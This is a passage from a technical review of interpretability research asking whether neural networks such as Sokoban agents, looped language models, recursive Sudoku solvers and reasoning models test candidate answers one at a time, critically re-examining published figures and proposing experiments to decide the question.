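Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly the term is defined. The agent considers several routes, as the team's definition of search requires, but it mostly selects whichever connects first. FAR AI had also described the maze network as technically a learned optimizer, but judged its range of goals too limited for it to be useful in studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban agent has a richer plan and builds it more flexibly, but calling it a mesa-optimizer adds little to the description of its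 mechanism.

Several parts of the agent's behaviour also remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps, and the team can't say how or when it decides to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can also change which plan it picks without improving the solution.

The team tried to write out the network's algorithm as an explicit causal graph, but this didn't work well. Neither did several standard interpretability tools, including automated circuit discovery, which searches for the connections that matter to a behaviour. A stricter test would be to write a working program from the team's description, run it on new levels and check whether it abandons the same fragments as the network at the same ticks and settles on the same routes.

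## Looped networks read at every step: guesses, traps and reversals

Researchers trained most of the Sokoban probes on what the agent eventually did, so the probes could miss candidates that it dropped. Looped models largely avoid this problem. They apply the same block of layers to a hidden state many times before answering, and their own output layers can turn that state into an answer after any pass, so researchers can read an answer the model later abandons as easily as the one it keeps.

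### Reading an answer after every pass

Huginn is a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers turn the text into a starting state h₀, a block R of four layers updates that state again and again, and a final stage C turns it into scores for the next word. The readout after pass i is

hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁), pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ)),

where softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Huginn's developers varied the number of passes at random during training, so C learned to read states from every depth. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, therefore treat pᵢ as exactly what the model would answer if it stopped at pass i. This is less safe when a model writes longer text. As *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) explains, the output layers also draw on earlier words, whose states come from the full-length run.

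The readout makes any decision look a little like competition, because one option's probability can only rise if the others fall. The leading option may also just be the one the evidence favours so far, rather than a candidate under test.

### When the leading answer changes

Cui and Ye put together 260 four-choice questions and ran Huginn for 30 passes on each, with the answers in 25 random orders. One question says that starfish aren't fish and asks what they are. The model first favours "fish" and later switches to "echinoderm".

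A case counted as a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, a different option later did the same, and that second option was the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The final answer was correct in 52% of reversals.

Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, but 33% is the fairer comparison because their shares for the three wrong options add up to 100%. That total also implies that either Huginn never abandoned a correct answer or the table omits those cases.

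Other tests of Huginn make the second explanation more likely. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, compared Huginn's leading answer after pass 4 with its answer after pass 32, on 128 questions from each of two standard tests. On MMLU, which covers academic subjects, 24 answers went from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong answer to another. On ARC, which has school science questions, the counts were 23, 27 and 51. Most changes on both tests ended on a wrong answer, though the ARC figures are weaker evidence because Huginn got only 21% of the questions right in this format, below the 25% expected from guessing.

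Cui and Ye also report that cases with a reversal were 34% more accurate than cases without one, and conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises. If the 34% is a relative difference, the two accuracies were roughly 52% and 39%. If it is a gap in percentage points, the cases without a reversal were at 18%, worse than guessing. Either way, this is a correlation that could result from how they sorted the cases. Every reversal in their table starts from a wrong answer that the model later dropped, while the cases without a reversal include all those in which the model kept a tempting wrong answer for 30 passes.

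Luo and Yu better show whether something pushes against the leading answer. They reassigned the actual changes in the four options' scores among the options in every possible way. With the changes shuffled, the leader would have survived to the end 82% of the time on MMLU and 77% on ARC, compared with the actual 78% and 70%. Huginn's updates therefore lean slightly against whichever answer is ahead. A check that rejects bad leaders would have this effect, but so would an early lead that fades as more information arrives. On ARC, about as many of the extra changes of answer went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

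### How long the model takes to settle

To test whether harder choices take longer, Cui and Ye replaced the plausible wrong options with unrelated ones. They treated the model as exploring until its probabilities had almost stopped changing for three passes in a row. In their results, they report that exploration lasted 54% longer on average with plausible options, but in their abstract they write that implausible options shorten it by 54%. These can't both be right. Their measurements imply a reduction of about 35%, because going from 154 units of time to 100 is a drop of 54/154.

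Serial testing could explain the delay, since a tempting wrong option might take up a few passes before failing a check. Competition between options could explain it equally well, because closely matched options take longer to separate.

In a third version of the questions, none of the options was correct, and the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 passes. Cui and Ye describe the process as a search that ends only when it finds something, but the experimenters fixed the number of passes, so nothing in the model ended the search. A satisficer with no acceptable option would never settle, but it should take up the four options in turn, so that each leads for a while and then falls. The published curves would blur such a sequence into a flat spread because they are averages over 25 answer orders. If four weak options were competing instead, the probabilities would be flat in every run,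 so the individual runs could distinguish the two explanations.

### Plateaus and sudden solutions

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, looked at individual runs of a much smaller network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights and fills in puzzle grids. It makes up to 16 passes, and its training scores the grid against the solution after every pass. It solves 55.0% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

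On a single puzzle, HRM's error drops quickly to a fairly low level, then either stays there or, after many passes, falls to zero almost at once. These sudden falls happen at different passes on different puzzles, so the error averaged over the test puzzles falls smoothly and looks like refinement. This is a real example of the averaging problem described earlier.

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, measured the jump in a related design, the Tiny Recursive Model. They ran it on 1,000 hard Sudokus and aligned the solved ones at the pass that produced the solution. In puzzles that took more than 16 passes, the state holding the answer typically changed by 24% of its size on the pass before the solution and by 88% on the solving pass. The change on the solving pass was the largest up to that point in 99.3% of these puzzles. The network then settled,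 and it kept the solution in 859 of the 875 puzzles it solved at some point.

If the whole grid is the candidate, serial testing predicts a jump from a wrong grid to a right one. The plateau before the jump is harder to explain. A serial tester should reject one grid after another during those passes, but Ren and Liu found that HRM's state lingered around one spot. They call the process guessing and say that HRM takes the first stable state it reaches.

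### Traps

A fixed point is a state that the network's update leaves unchanged:

z* = F(z*, x),

where F is one pass and x is the puzzle. If nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is an attractor. Ren and Liu found attractors at correct grids and also at wrong ones. In one puzzle where HRM lingered and then jumped, they restarted the network from many different states. Wherever they started it closer to the correct attractor, it reached the solution in one or two passes. From states closer to the false one, it stayed trapped for many passes or for good.

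To find out what makes a wrong grid attractive, they counted its conflicts:

E = Σᵤ Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1),

where u runs over all rows, columns and boxes and d over the nine digits. A row with three 5s, for example, adds 2. A legal grid scores 0. Around the false attractor E was at a shallow minimum, so the state had to pass through slightly worse grids to reach the solution. A network that only ever reduced conflicts would get stuck there. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM actually minimises E, but if it did, E would be an error signal that guides each adjustment. It would not be a verdict that throws out the whole grid.

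False fixed points may not be the usual reason for failure. Krishna and colleagues found that the Tiny Recursive Model's state kept moving strongly on puzzles it hadn't solved after 512 passes. Many early failures only needed more passes, since the longer run raised the share solved from 59.2% to 87.5%. Half of the late solutions came by pass 62, so the chance of solving an unsolved puzzle was about 0.9% per pass up to then and 0.2% afterwards. The mix of easy and hard puzzles could explain this decline.

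HRM can also move away from a correct answer after reaching it. Ren and Liu gave it nearly complete Sudokus, some with a single empty cell, and it kept the right solution only about 75% of the time. A serial tester, by contrast, should stop once its check passes. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles. When Ren and Liu added partly solved copies of those puzzles to the training data, the instability disappeared and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose to 59.9%.

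They then gave the network more chances to reach the correct solution. They ran each puzzle with its digits relabelled in nine ways, used ten versions of the network saved at different points in training, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. Relabelling alone raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%, and using the ten versions alone raised it to 64.2%. Combining both methods with the extra training data raised it to 96.9%.

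Ren and Liu see this gain as further evidence of guessing. But each added guess was a whole run of the network, and an outside program collected and compared the guesses. The result shows that different starts lead to different answers, which attractors would also explain. The runs also weren't independent. If each relabelled copy had an independent 55% chance of success and the vote always picked a correct answer when there was one, nine copies would solve 99.9% of puzzles.

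### Leaving an answer without rejecting it

A system can hold one answer for a long time and then switch without checking anything. Take a single number x, start it at −0.5, and apply the same rule at every pass:

x ← x + x² + 0.01.

Suppose the readout is answer A while x is below 0.5 and answer B once x reaches 0.5. Each pass adds x² + 0.01 to x, which is very little when x is near zero, so x takes from pass 5 to pass 19 to go from −0.08 to 0.08. It then speeds up, and the readout switches to B at pass 27. Over 30 passes, this counts as a reversal under Cui and Ye's definition. If A is wrong and B is right, it also looks like error correction, though nothing in the rule evaluates A.

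Real networks have far more dimensions, but researchers have found related behaviour in them. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that vary only the starting state, over grids of 200 × 200 points, with the model and problem fixed. Krishna and colleagues say that such work links long reasoning runs to transient chaos, in which a state wanders unpredictably before it settles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites studies in which random noise frees such networks from attractors. The noise doesn't depend on whether the current answer is wrong, so a network can escape a wrong answer without detecting the error.

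A network with attractors could still be checking candidates. Any serial tester built from a neural network is also a dynamical system, and its candidates might well be states in which it lingers. The attractor and serial-testing accounts differ over whether evaluating a candidate causes the network to leave it.

### Evidence for gradual refinement

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) intervened on HRM's hidden state and concluded, unlike Ren and Liu, that HRM progressively refines a solution held in its high-level state. HRM updates this state less often than its low-level state. Freezing the high-level state from pass 1 onwards lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 9.1 percentage points. Freezing it from pass 4 lowered the share by 2.0 points, and later freezes lowered it even less. Copying a later high-level state into an early pass slightly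 improved the result, and copying an earlier one into a late pass slightly worsened it.

These results are also averages, over 1,000 puzzles. Freezing the state harms only the puzzles that HRM would have solved later, and fewer of those remain at each pass. The harm would therefore decline in the same way if HRM solved each puzzle suddenly, but at different times. The interventions show where HRM holds its current answer, but not whether it changes that answer gradually or in jumps.

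Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with serial testing. They replaced the high-level state at one pass with the state from a different puzzle. Doing this at pass 4 moved the output towards the other puzzle's grid and lowered cell accuracy by 60.6 points. HRM apparently failed to recover in the remaining passes, even though it receives its own puzzle's clues again at every pass. A check against those clues should have rejected the other puzzle's grid. However, HRM's training never included such a mismatch, so it may handle its own wrong candidates better.

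Rodrigues and Kang also looked for something like a verdict. By the last pass, linear probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a cell's digit broke a row, column or box rule. To test whether HRM uses this information, they removed each probe's direction ŵ from the state z:

z ← z − (zᵀŵ)ŵ.

Removing the probe's direction did no more damage than removing random directions, so the rule violations that the probe detects don't appear to control what HRM does next. The test could have missed a real check, because retraining the probe gave a somewhat different direction each time, which suggests that several directions carry the same information. Judging whether one cell breaks a rule is also a much narrower task than judging the whole grid.

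*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar result for Ouro, another looped language model. Given one right and one wrong attempt at the same logic question, a probe on the first 48 tokens scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But pushing the hidden state along directions taken from such probes didn't improve the answers.

Results from Sokoban also support refinement. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that loops up to 16 times before each move and, unlike the DRC agent, carries no memory from one move to the next. The researchers used a search program to find the best solutions to 50,000 Boxoban levels, then trained probes to predict the pushes in those solutions. Because these labels come from the puzzle and not from the agent's later behaviour, the results are easier to interpret as a measure of plan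 quality than the earlier improvement over the DRC's ticks.

| Push in the best solution | Probe accuracy after 1 loop | After 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 50% | 75% |
| Fourth | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 27% | 30% |

Before any looping, a probe on the encoded board predicted the next push correctly 27% of the time, while a random choice among unobstructed pushes would be correct 42% of the time. Most of the later improvement is in the nearest pushes, and the distant part of the plan stays vague. A tester that replaced whole plans should improve near and distant pushes together. The pattern therefore favours refinement or testing one push at a time, although distant pushes may be harder to predict because a level can have several equally good solutions. These figures are also averages over many levels.

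### Halting as an acceptance test

The agent in *Looped Actor* stops looping when its action probabilities change by less than a fixed amount between loops. On levels it solved, the average number of loops rose from about 6 with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining. On levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to the number of pushes remaining. The rule measures only stability, so the agent will also stop on a bad plan that is no longer changing. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a Tiny Recursive Model settled firmly when working on abstract grid puzzles but got only 1.3% of them exactly right.

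HRM's halting rule comes closer to an acceptance test because the network learns it. After each pass, a small linear layer reads the high-level state and produces one score for halting and one for continuing, and the network stops if the halting score is higher. Training makes the halting score an estimate of how good the current answer is. Like a satisficer's verdict, the score comes after a proposed answer and determines whether the run ends.

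Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, provide figures on how well such a score separates right answers from wrong ones. They ran the Tiny Recursive Model, which has a similar halting score, for 6,400 steps per puzzle and picked one answer from each run, either the one with the highest halting score or a correct one identified by a program that checks answers against the puzzle's rules.

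| Puzzle | Normal run | Long run, highest halting score | Long run, true checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 86.0% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Maze | 91.6% | 85.1% | 91.6% |
| Nurikabe | 83.8% | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| Tapa | 72.8% | 67.7% | 75.4% |

On Sudoku, the learned score is almost as good as a true checker. On mazes and two kinds of shading puzzle, it sometimes ranks a wrong answer above a right one from the same run, and the extra steps make the result worse. On these puzzles, the rule for accepting an answer differs from what training was meant to produce, and the difference shows when the network runs far longer than usual.

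But the halting score covers only half of serial testing. The halting rule can accept an answer, but there is no evidence that it causes the jump from a wrong answer to a right one. When the score favors continuing, HRM applies the same update to the same state. Nothing feeds the score back into the network or makes it propose a different answer. Rodrigues and Kang switched off early stopping for their experiments, and HRM still reached its solutions.

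### An experiment that would decide

Changing the puzzle halfway through a run wouldn't establish whether a network tests candidates serially. If an experimenter altered a clue so that a correct grid became wrong, a serial tester would drop the grid, but a network that doesn't test candidates might drop it too, because the change would also alter the update rule and could remove the attractor. Shi and colleagues showed that adding tentative digits to the input can send the same starting state to a different answer, and they proved for small 4×4 Sudoku networks that changing the input can eliminate a false fixed point.

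A better experiment would change only the verdict, as proposed earlier for the Sokoban agent. HRM makes this practical because it stores 512 numbers for each cell, and its output layer uses them to choose among about ten symbols. The numbers can therefore shift along hundreds of directions without affecting that choice. While HRM holds a correct grid, the experimenter could shift them along one of these directions to lower the halting score, switch off early stopping, and let the network continue. In other runs, the experimenter would raise the score while HRM holds a wrong grid that it is about to change.

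If the score acts as a check inside the loop, HRM should abandon the correct grid in the first case and keep the wrong one for longer in the second. Random edits of the same size that also leave the readout's output unchanged should have neither effect. The experimenter would then repeat this with other possible verdict signals, such as a probe trained to tell right grids from wrong ones.

An edit could still make HRM drop a grid by accidentally pushing the state out of its attractor, so the edit has to work across many puzzles. The way out of an attractor should depend on the puzzle and the current state, but a verdict of "wrong" should mean the same thing in every puzzle. A single direction for that verdict, learned from some puzzles, should therefore make HRM drop correct grids in puzzles it has never seen.

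## Systems built to propose, check and retry

A method for finding hidden verdicts in networks like HRM should first find them in systems known to have them. Researchers have built several systems to propose and check candidates, or taught them to do so through examples. Some of these systems also show how a system can produce useless retries.

### An agent that imagines routes

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent agent on 4×4 grid mazes. In each 20-second episode, the agent first finds a hidden goal. It then restarts from random squares and earns a reward each time it returns to the goal. At every step it can move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route, which takes 120. An imagined route, or rollout, has up to eight moves. The agent samples these moves from its own policy,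 and a learned model of the maze predicts where they lead. The network then receives the imagined moves and a single bit that records whether they reached the expected goal.

Each rollout therefore gives the agent a candidate route and an evaluation of that route. The designers supplied both, but training determined when the agent imagines a route and how it responds to the evaluation.

To measure that response, Jensen and colleagues stopped the agent just after it had first found the goal and sampled rollouts until they had one success and one failure from the same maze, position and hidden state. The agent was more likely to take the first imagined move after a successful rollout and less likely to after a failed one. It was also more likely to imagine another route after a failure than after a success. This is close to the third signature, in which the verdict controls whether the system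 stops or tries again. But the successful and failed routes also contained different moves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the verdict's effect. An experimenter could isolate it in this agent by flipping the bit and leaving the list of moves unchanged.

The agent isn't a strict serial tester, because a failed rollout only makes a move less likely and the agent can still take it. Jensen and colleagues think that each rollout improves a single policy, and that the agent doesn't store several routes and choose between them, though they didn't test its memory directly. They compare the change in the hidden state h to a standard learning rule,

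Δh ∝ (R − b) ∇ₕ log P(τ),

where τ is the rollout, R is its reward, b is a baseline, and the last term is the direction in which changing h makes that route more likely. A rollout that beats the baseline moves h in that direction, and a worse one moves it the opposite way. The agent thus tests whole routes one at a time, but uses the results to refine its policy gradually.

The trained agents chose a rollout on about 30% of steps, mostly early in a trial and far from the goal. The 94 people who did the same task also paused longest in those situations. Across individual decisions, the correlation between people's thinking time and the agents' probability of a rollout was 0.19, but fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance to the goal.

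A serial tester should think longer when the goal is farther away. If each imagined move has an 80% chance of being right, a two-move route succeeds 64% of the time and takes 1.6 tries on average, while a six-move route succeeds 26% of the time and takes 3.8. But extending a single path would also take longer for distant goals, as with the Sokoban agent.

Forcing the agent to do more rollouts shortened its path back to the goal, with gains up to at least 15 rollouts. In a more informative control, the team blanked the rollouts' results but let the network run for just as many steps, and the improvement was much smaller. The agent benefits mainly from the information in the results and only a little from the extra processing. The Sokoban experiments with thinking steps have no equivalent control, because nobody has found a separate result to blank.

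Jensen and colleagues also corrected for a bias that arises when a series ends at its first success. Suppose a system passes half of its tries, never improves, and stops at the first pass. In every series with at least three tries, the first two must have failed, while half of the third tries pass, so the success rate seems to jump from 0% to 50%. The team therefore drew a second rollout each time the agent chose to imagine a route, and used it only for measurement. The agent's rollouts still improved over a series. The team saw a similar rise in rats' hippocampal replays, bursts of brain activity that trace routes through a maze, but couldn't draw a second sample from the rats.

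### Teaching a language model to search in writing

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained two versions of a 250-million-parameter language model from scratch on 500,000 Countdown problems. One learned from written records of searches, including dead ends, and the other only from correct solutions. Twelve simple programs generated the searches, which reached the target only 57% of the time. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems, while the other solved 25.73%, despite seeing almost twice as many correct solutions in training.

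In one record, the search has to make 18 from the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44. It tries dozens of operations before it finds 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The record lists the numbers that remain after each operation. It also shows which earlier point the search returns to and whether a final result equals the target, so the text contains candidates, verdicts and a memory of past attempts.

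However, the comparison favours the search model, which can try many candidates within one answer while the other model gets a single attempt. The gap shows that many attempts work better than one, but it doesn't show that making them in sequence helps.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further with methods that favoured correct answers, which raised its accuracy by about five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original searches had failed, so they weren't just repeating recorded searches.

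### When a check is worth having

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal version of this procedure in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. They trained models with 1, 4 and 16 million weights to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudokus without natural language. To multiply 23 by 12, for example, a model can go from 23 × 12 + 0 to 23 × 10 + 46 and then to 276. After each step, the same model labels the step right or wrong.

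If Sₜ is the current state, Rₜ₊₁ the proposed step and Vₜ₊₁ its label, the retry rule is

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ if Vₜ₊₁ is "wrong",
Sₜ₊₁ = T(Sₜ, Rₜ₊₁) otherwise,

where T carries out the step. The network learns the proposals and the labels, but the researchers wrote the rule that connects them. After a rejection, the model sees exactly the same state as before, with no record of the failed step. It proposes something different only because its output is partly random. It is therefore a serial tester without the fourth signature, a memory of rejected candidates.

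The benefit of such a check is easy to calculate in a simplified problem that takes n correct steps. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance that the check rejects a right step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With unlimited retries, the chance that an accepted step is right is

p = μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊],

and the chance of solving the whole problem is pⁿ, compared with μⁿ without a check. Rearranging p > μ gives e₋ + e₊ < 1, so the check only has to be better than guessing.

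Suppose a problem takes ten steps and μ, the chance that a proposed step is right, is 0.9. Without a check, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. If a check rejects 20% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones, p, the chance that an accepted step is right, rises to 0.96 and the model succeeds 66% of the time. If a coin toss replaces the check, the model rejects half of its steps and makes twice as many proposals as it would without a check, but p is still 0.9 and the model still succeeds 35% of the time. Its record would be full of rejections and retries that don't improve its success rate.

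The calculation assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. Yu and colleagues note that a rejection may be a sign that the model handles this kind of state badly. If so, later attempts are less likely to be right, and the check has to be more accurate to help.

Sometimes the model accepts a wrong step, and every continuation from there fails. In a second version, the model returns to an earlier state after m rejections in a row. On long enough problems, this helps if m is large enough and the model rejects steps more often from states that can't lead to a correct answer than from states that can. In the experiments, going back helped with Sudoku, where a wrong grid can visibly break the rules, but not with multiplication, where finding an earlier mistake means redoing the calculation.

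Learning to label steps also made some models better at proposing them, even with the checks switched off. An improvement after training on self-checks is therefore not evidence that the model uses them. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on the kinds of problem the models had trained on, but it didn't make the checks better overall. The models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more incorrect ones. This tradeoff makes sense when tries are limited, because every false rejection uses one up.

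### Going back without a verdict

Language models use attention heads to pick out earlier positions in a text and copy information from them. In *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026) prove that two layers with two such heads are enough for depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before returning to try another. From the current point v, the rule is

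next(v) = an unvisited neighbour of v, if there is one; otherwise the point from which the search reached v.

The first layer determines whether any neighbour is still unvisited. In the second layer, one head finds the next neighbour and the other finds the point to return to. On a tree with n points, the model makes 2(n − 1) moves and returns to the start.

This construction backtracks only when it has no new points to visit, and it continues until it has visited them all. It tracks which points it has visited but never evaluates anything. It would need a goal check and a stopping rule to become a serial tester.

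Dutta and colleagues derived the weights mathematically, so their proof doesn't show that training would produce them. But it suggests an experiment on trained models. If one head finds the return point, disabling that head should disrupt returns and leave forward steps intact.

### Copying the form of search

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, made a fairer comparison than the one in *Stream of Search*. They trained one set of small models on written depth-first searches and another on correct solutions only, and gave both the same test-time compute. The search models used it for one long search, and the direct models for many independent attempts. The search models did better on Sudoku, but the direct models did better on Countdown.

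A written search is at a disadvantage because it is long, and each new word or symbol has to attend to all the earlier ones. A single text of 4,096 symbols requires about eight times as much attention computation as eight texts of 512, although the rest of the computation is the same. The direct models also had an outside program to check their answers, and it counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. When the team took the most common Countdown answer instead, accuracy was about the same as with one attempt. Independent attempts checked in this way are therefore also a form of generate-and-test, with the test outside the network.

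Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to depth. Countdown with four numbers takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has dozens of empty cells. When they chained two Countdown problems together, the direct models' lead shrank and sometimes reversed. Making Sudokus easier narrowed the search model's lead at the larger of two model sizes, but the results at the smaller size were unclear.

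On Countdown, the search model also picked up the inefficiency of the depth-first program it learned from. It tended to make more mistakes on the problems where the program had made more, while the direct model solved most of its problems in fewer than ten attempts. Increasing the search model's size from 3 million to 144 million weights didn't improve its performance, which was already close to the program's 57% success rate.

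Some of the written steps were unnecessary. A model trained on searches that left out one intermediate step solved 124 of 200 problems, up from 102 for the original model. The new model failed 19 problems that the original had solved, although the paper describes its solutions as a superset of the original's. If a model can do part of its search without writing it down, a count of written rejections may miss some of the candidates it considers.

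After reinforcement learning, the search model solved nearly 70% of Countdown problems, and its pattern of mistakes became less like that of the program it had learned from. The direct model solved just over 40% of problems at the first attempt, including most of those it had previously solved only in some of 64 attempts. But its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped much less.

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of retries by writing training examples that each contained a fixed number of wrong turns. They trained language models on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the final accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights on three kinds of puzzle. In Arc 1D, the easiest, the model must find the rule that transforms one row of numbers into another.

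| Wrong turns in each example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| One | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking. The Countdown result is solid, since training with one wrong turn also worked best for three other models. The two zero scores on Sudoku look more like failed training runs than an effect of the number of retries. Two other models scored 21% to 32% on Sudoku after training with wrong turns and 10% to 12% without them.

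For Countdown and Sudoku, the team made these examples by starting from a known solution and inserting wrong branches. With one wrong branch in every example, a model could learn to write a decoy, reject it and then give its real answer. Counting the tries would help detect this. If a model that really tests its candidates has a 50% chance of passing on each try, it stops after one try half the time and after two tries a quarter of the time, whereas a model that had learned the decoy would nearly always stop after two. An experimenter could also insert a correct answer as the first attempt and see whether the model rejects it.

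In a separate experiment on eight kinds of puzzle, before reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues trained models on solutions the models had written earlier. On most puzzles, solutions with wrong answers had much the same effect as correct ones. Most of these solutions contained no backtracking, so the result concerns written working in general. But the working had to match the puzzle. When the team took its backtracking examples and paired each solution with a different puzzle, later reinforcement learning became extremely ineffective.

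### From known systems to unknown ones

The next table applies five of the six signatures to these systems. It leaves out the absence of stored values, which is the weakest.

| Signature | Agent with rollouts | Model taught written search | Self-verifying models | Depth-first construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate at a time | Yes | Yes, in the text | Yes, one step | One point at a time |
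| Verdict after the proposal | Yes, one bit | Yes, in the text | Yes, a label | No |
| Verdict controls stopping or retrying | Partly | In the training text, but untested in the model | Yes, through a rule outside the network | No |
| Memory of rejected candidates | Only through changed probabilities | Yes, in the text | No | Yes, of visited points |
| Stopping time depends on proposal order | Untested | In the training text | Yes, for each step | No, it visits everything |

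Researchers can test whether a detection method finds verdicts by running it on the first and third systems. To estimate false alarms, they would also have to run it on systems that don't test candidates, such as a model trained only on correct solutions, and on self-verifying models whose labels they have replaced with coin tosses. Suppose the method flags 18 of 20 known testers and 6 of 20 known non-testers. A positive result on a new network would then triple the odds that it tests candidates, and a negative result would divide them by seven.

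Those odds apply only if the new network's verdict is at least as easy to detect as those of the known ones. The agent with rollouts receives its verdict through a dedicated input, and the self-verifying models write theirs as a label. But the Sokoban network stores negative signals in the same channels as its routes, so a method that works on the other systems could easily miss them.

The agent with rollouts could provide a harder test of the probe. Researchers could train the probe only on what the agent goes on to do, as the Sokoban teams did, without showing it the record of rollouts, and then count how many failed routes it recovers. If the probe missed most of them, its failure to find rejected plans in a Sokoban agent would be weak evidence that there were none.

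## Reasoning traces: how often a new candidate is tried, and whether the trial matters

Reasoning models seem the easiest systems to study, because they write out candidates, checks and rejections in ordinary language. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a precursor of DeepSeek-R1, had begun to interrupt its work on an algebra problem and go over it again. DeepSeek had only rewarded correct answers in the right format, without showing the model examples of this behaviour, which it called an "aha moment". It was unclear how often such moments lead to a different answer, and whether the model would have reached the same answer without them.

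### Four habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) sorted such behaviour into four kinds: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, on Countdown using the same reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama's traces contained little of either.

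The team next trained Llama on written examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. A habit of writing out trials evidently makes Countdown easier to learn, though this doesn't show that any particular trial changes the answer.

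Late in training, Qwen largely stopped writing verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just wrote one attempt after another until one worked. A count of written checks would fall, even though the text still looks like serial testing.

### What the counts miss

The simplest way to count retries is to search for words such as "wait". The English list in *The First Impression Problem* (2025) consists of "Wait" and "But". *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) used seven words, including "However" and "Alternatively". In that study, when a model stated an answer and then kept reasoning, one of these words came next only 52% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The share was about 40% on grade-school maths and 67% to 78% on competition maths. A word count therefore misses more retries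 on easy problems, which can exaggerate the difference between easy and hard problems. It also produces false alarms, because "but" can introduce a new fact and "wait" can open a recheck of the same answer.

Searching for the answer itself has a different weakness because it can't reveal abandoned candidates. *The First Impression Problem* describes a rule that selects the earliest passage containing the model's final answer. If a model first outputs 20 and later changes to 19, this rule selects the first passage containing 19 and skips the 20.

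Many studies therefore use another language model as a judge. Cheng and colleagues used theirs to find answer proposals, which are sentences that state an answer at which the model could plausibly stop. They checked the judge against 60 traces they had labelled by hand. On maths problems, 91% of the judge's picks were right and it found 79% of the proposals. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 87% and 91%. The true number of proposals would therefore be about 15% higher than the judge's count on maths and 5% lower on multiple choice. But the team also used the hand labels to refine the judge's instructions, and all 60 traces came from one model, so the judge may be less accurate on other traces.

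Human checks can also be one-sided. In *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), four people checked 426 candidate answers that a judge had found in 100 traces, and accepted 94% of them. They saw only the answers the judge had found, so the check doesn't measure how many candidates the judge missed.

Broader categories are harder to interpret. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for shifts and conflicts of perspective in traces on 8,262 problems. The model's agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 with a human rater and 0.88 with a second language model, though two models may share mistakes that a person wouldn't make. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace, the share of traces with perspective shifts was 21 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a related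 model without the reasoning training. But a conflict of perspectives isn't necessarily a failed check. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 compares "cast" with "flung" while rewriting a sentence and chooses "hurled", so it is weighing options against each other, which a satisficer wouldn't do.

### One answer, proposed again and again

Cheng and colleagues applied their judge to about 9,400 traces from three models with 32 billion weights each. One was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on R1's output. The questions came from five benchmarks covering maths, science and general knowledge.

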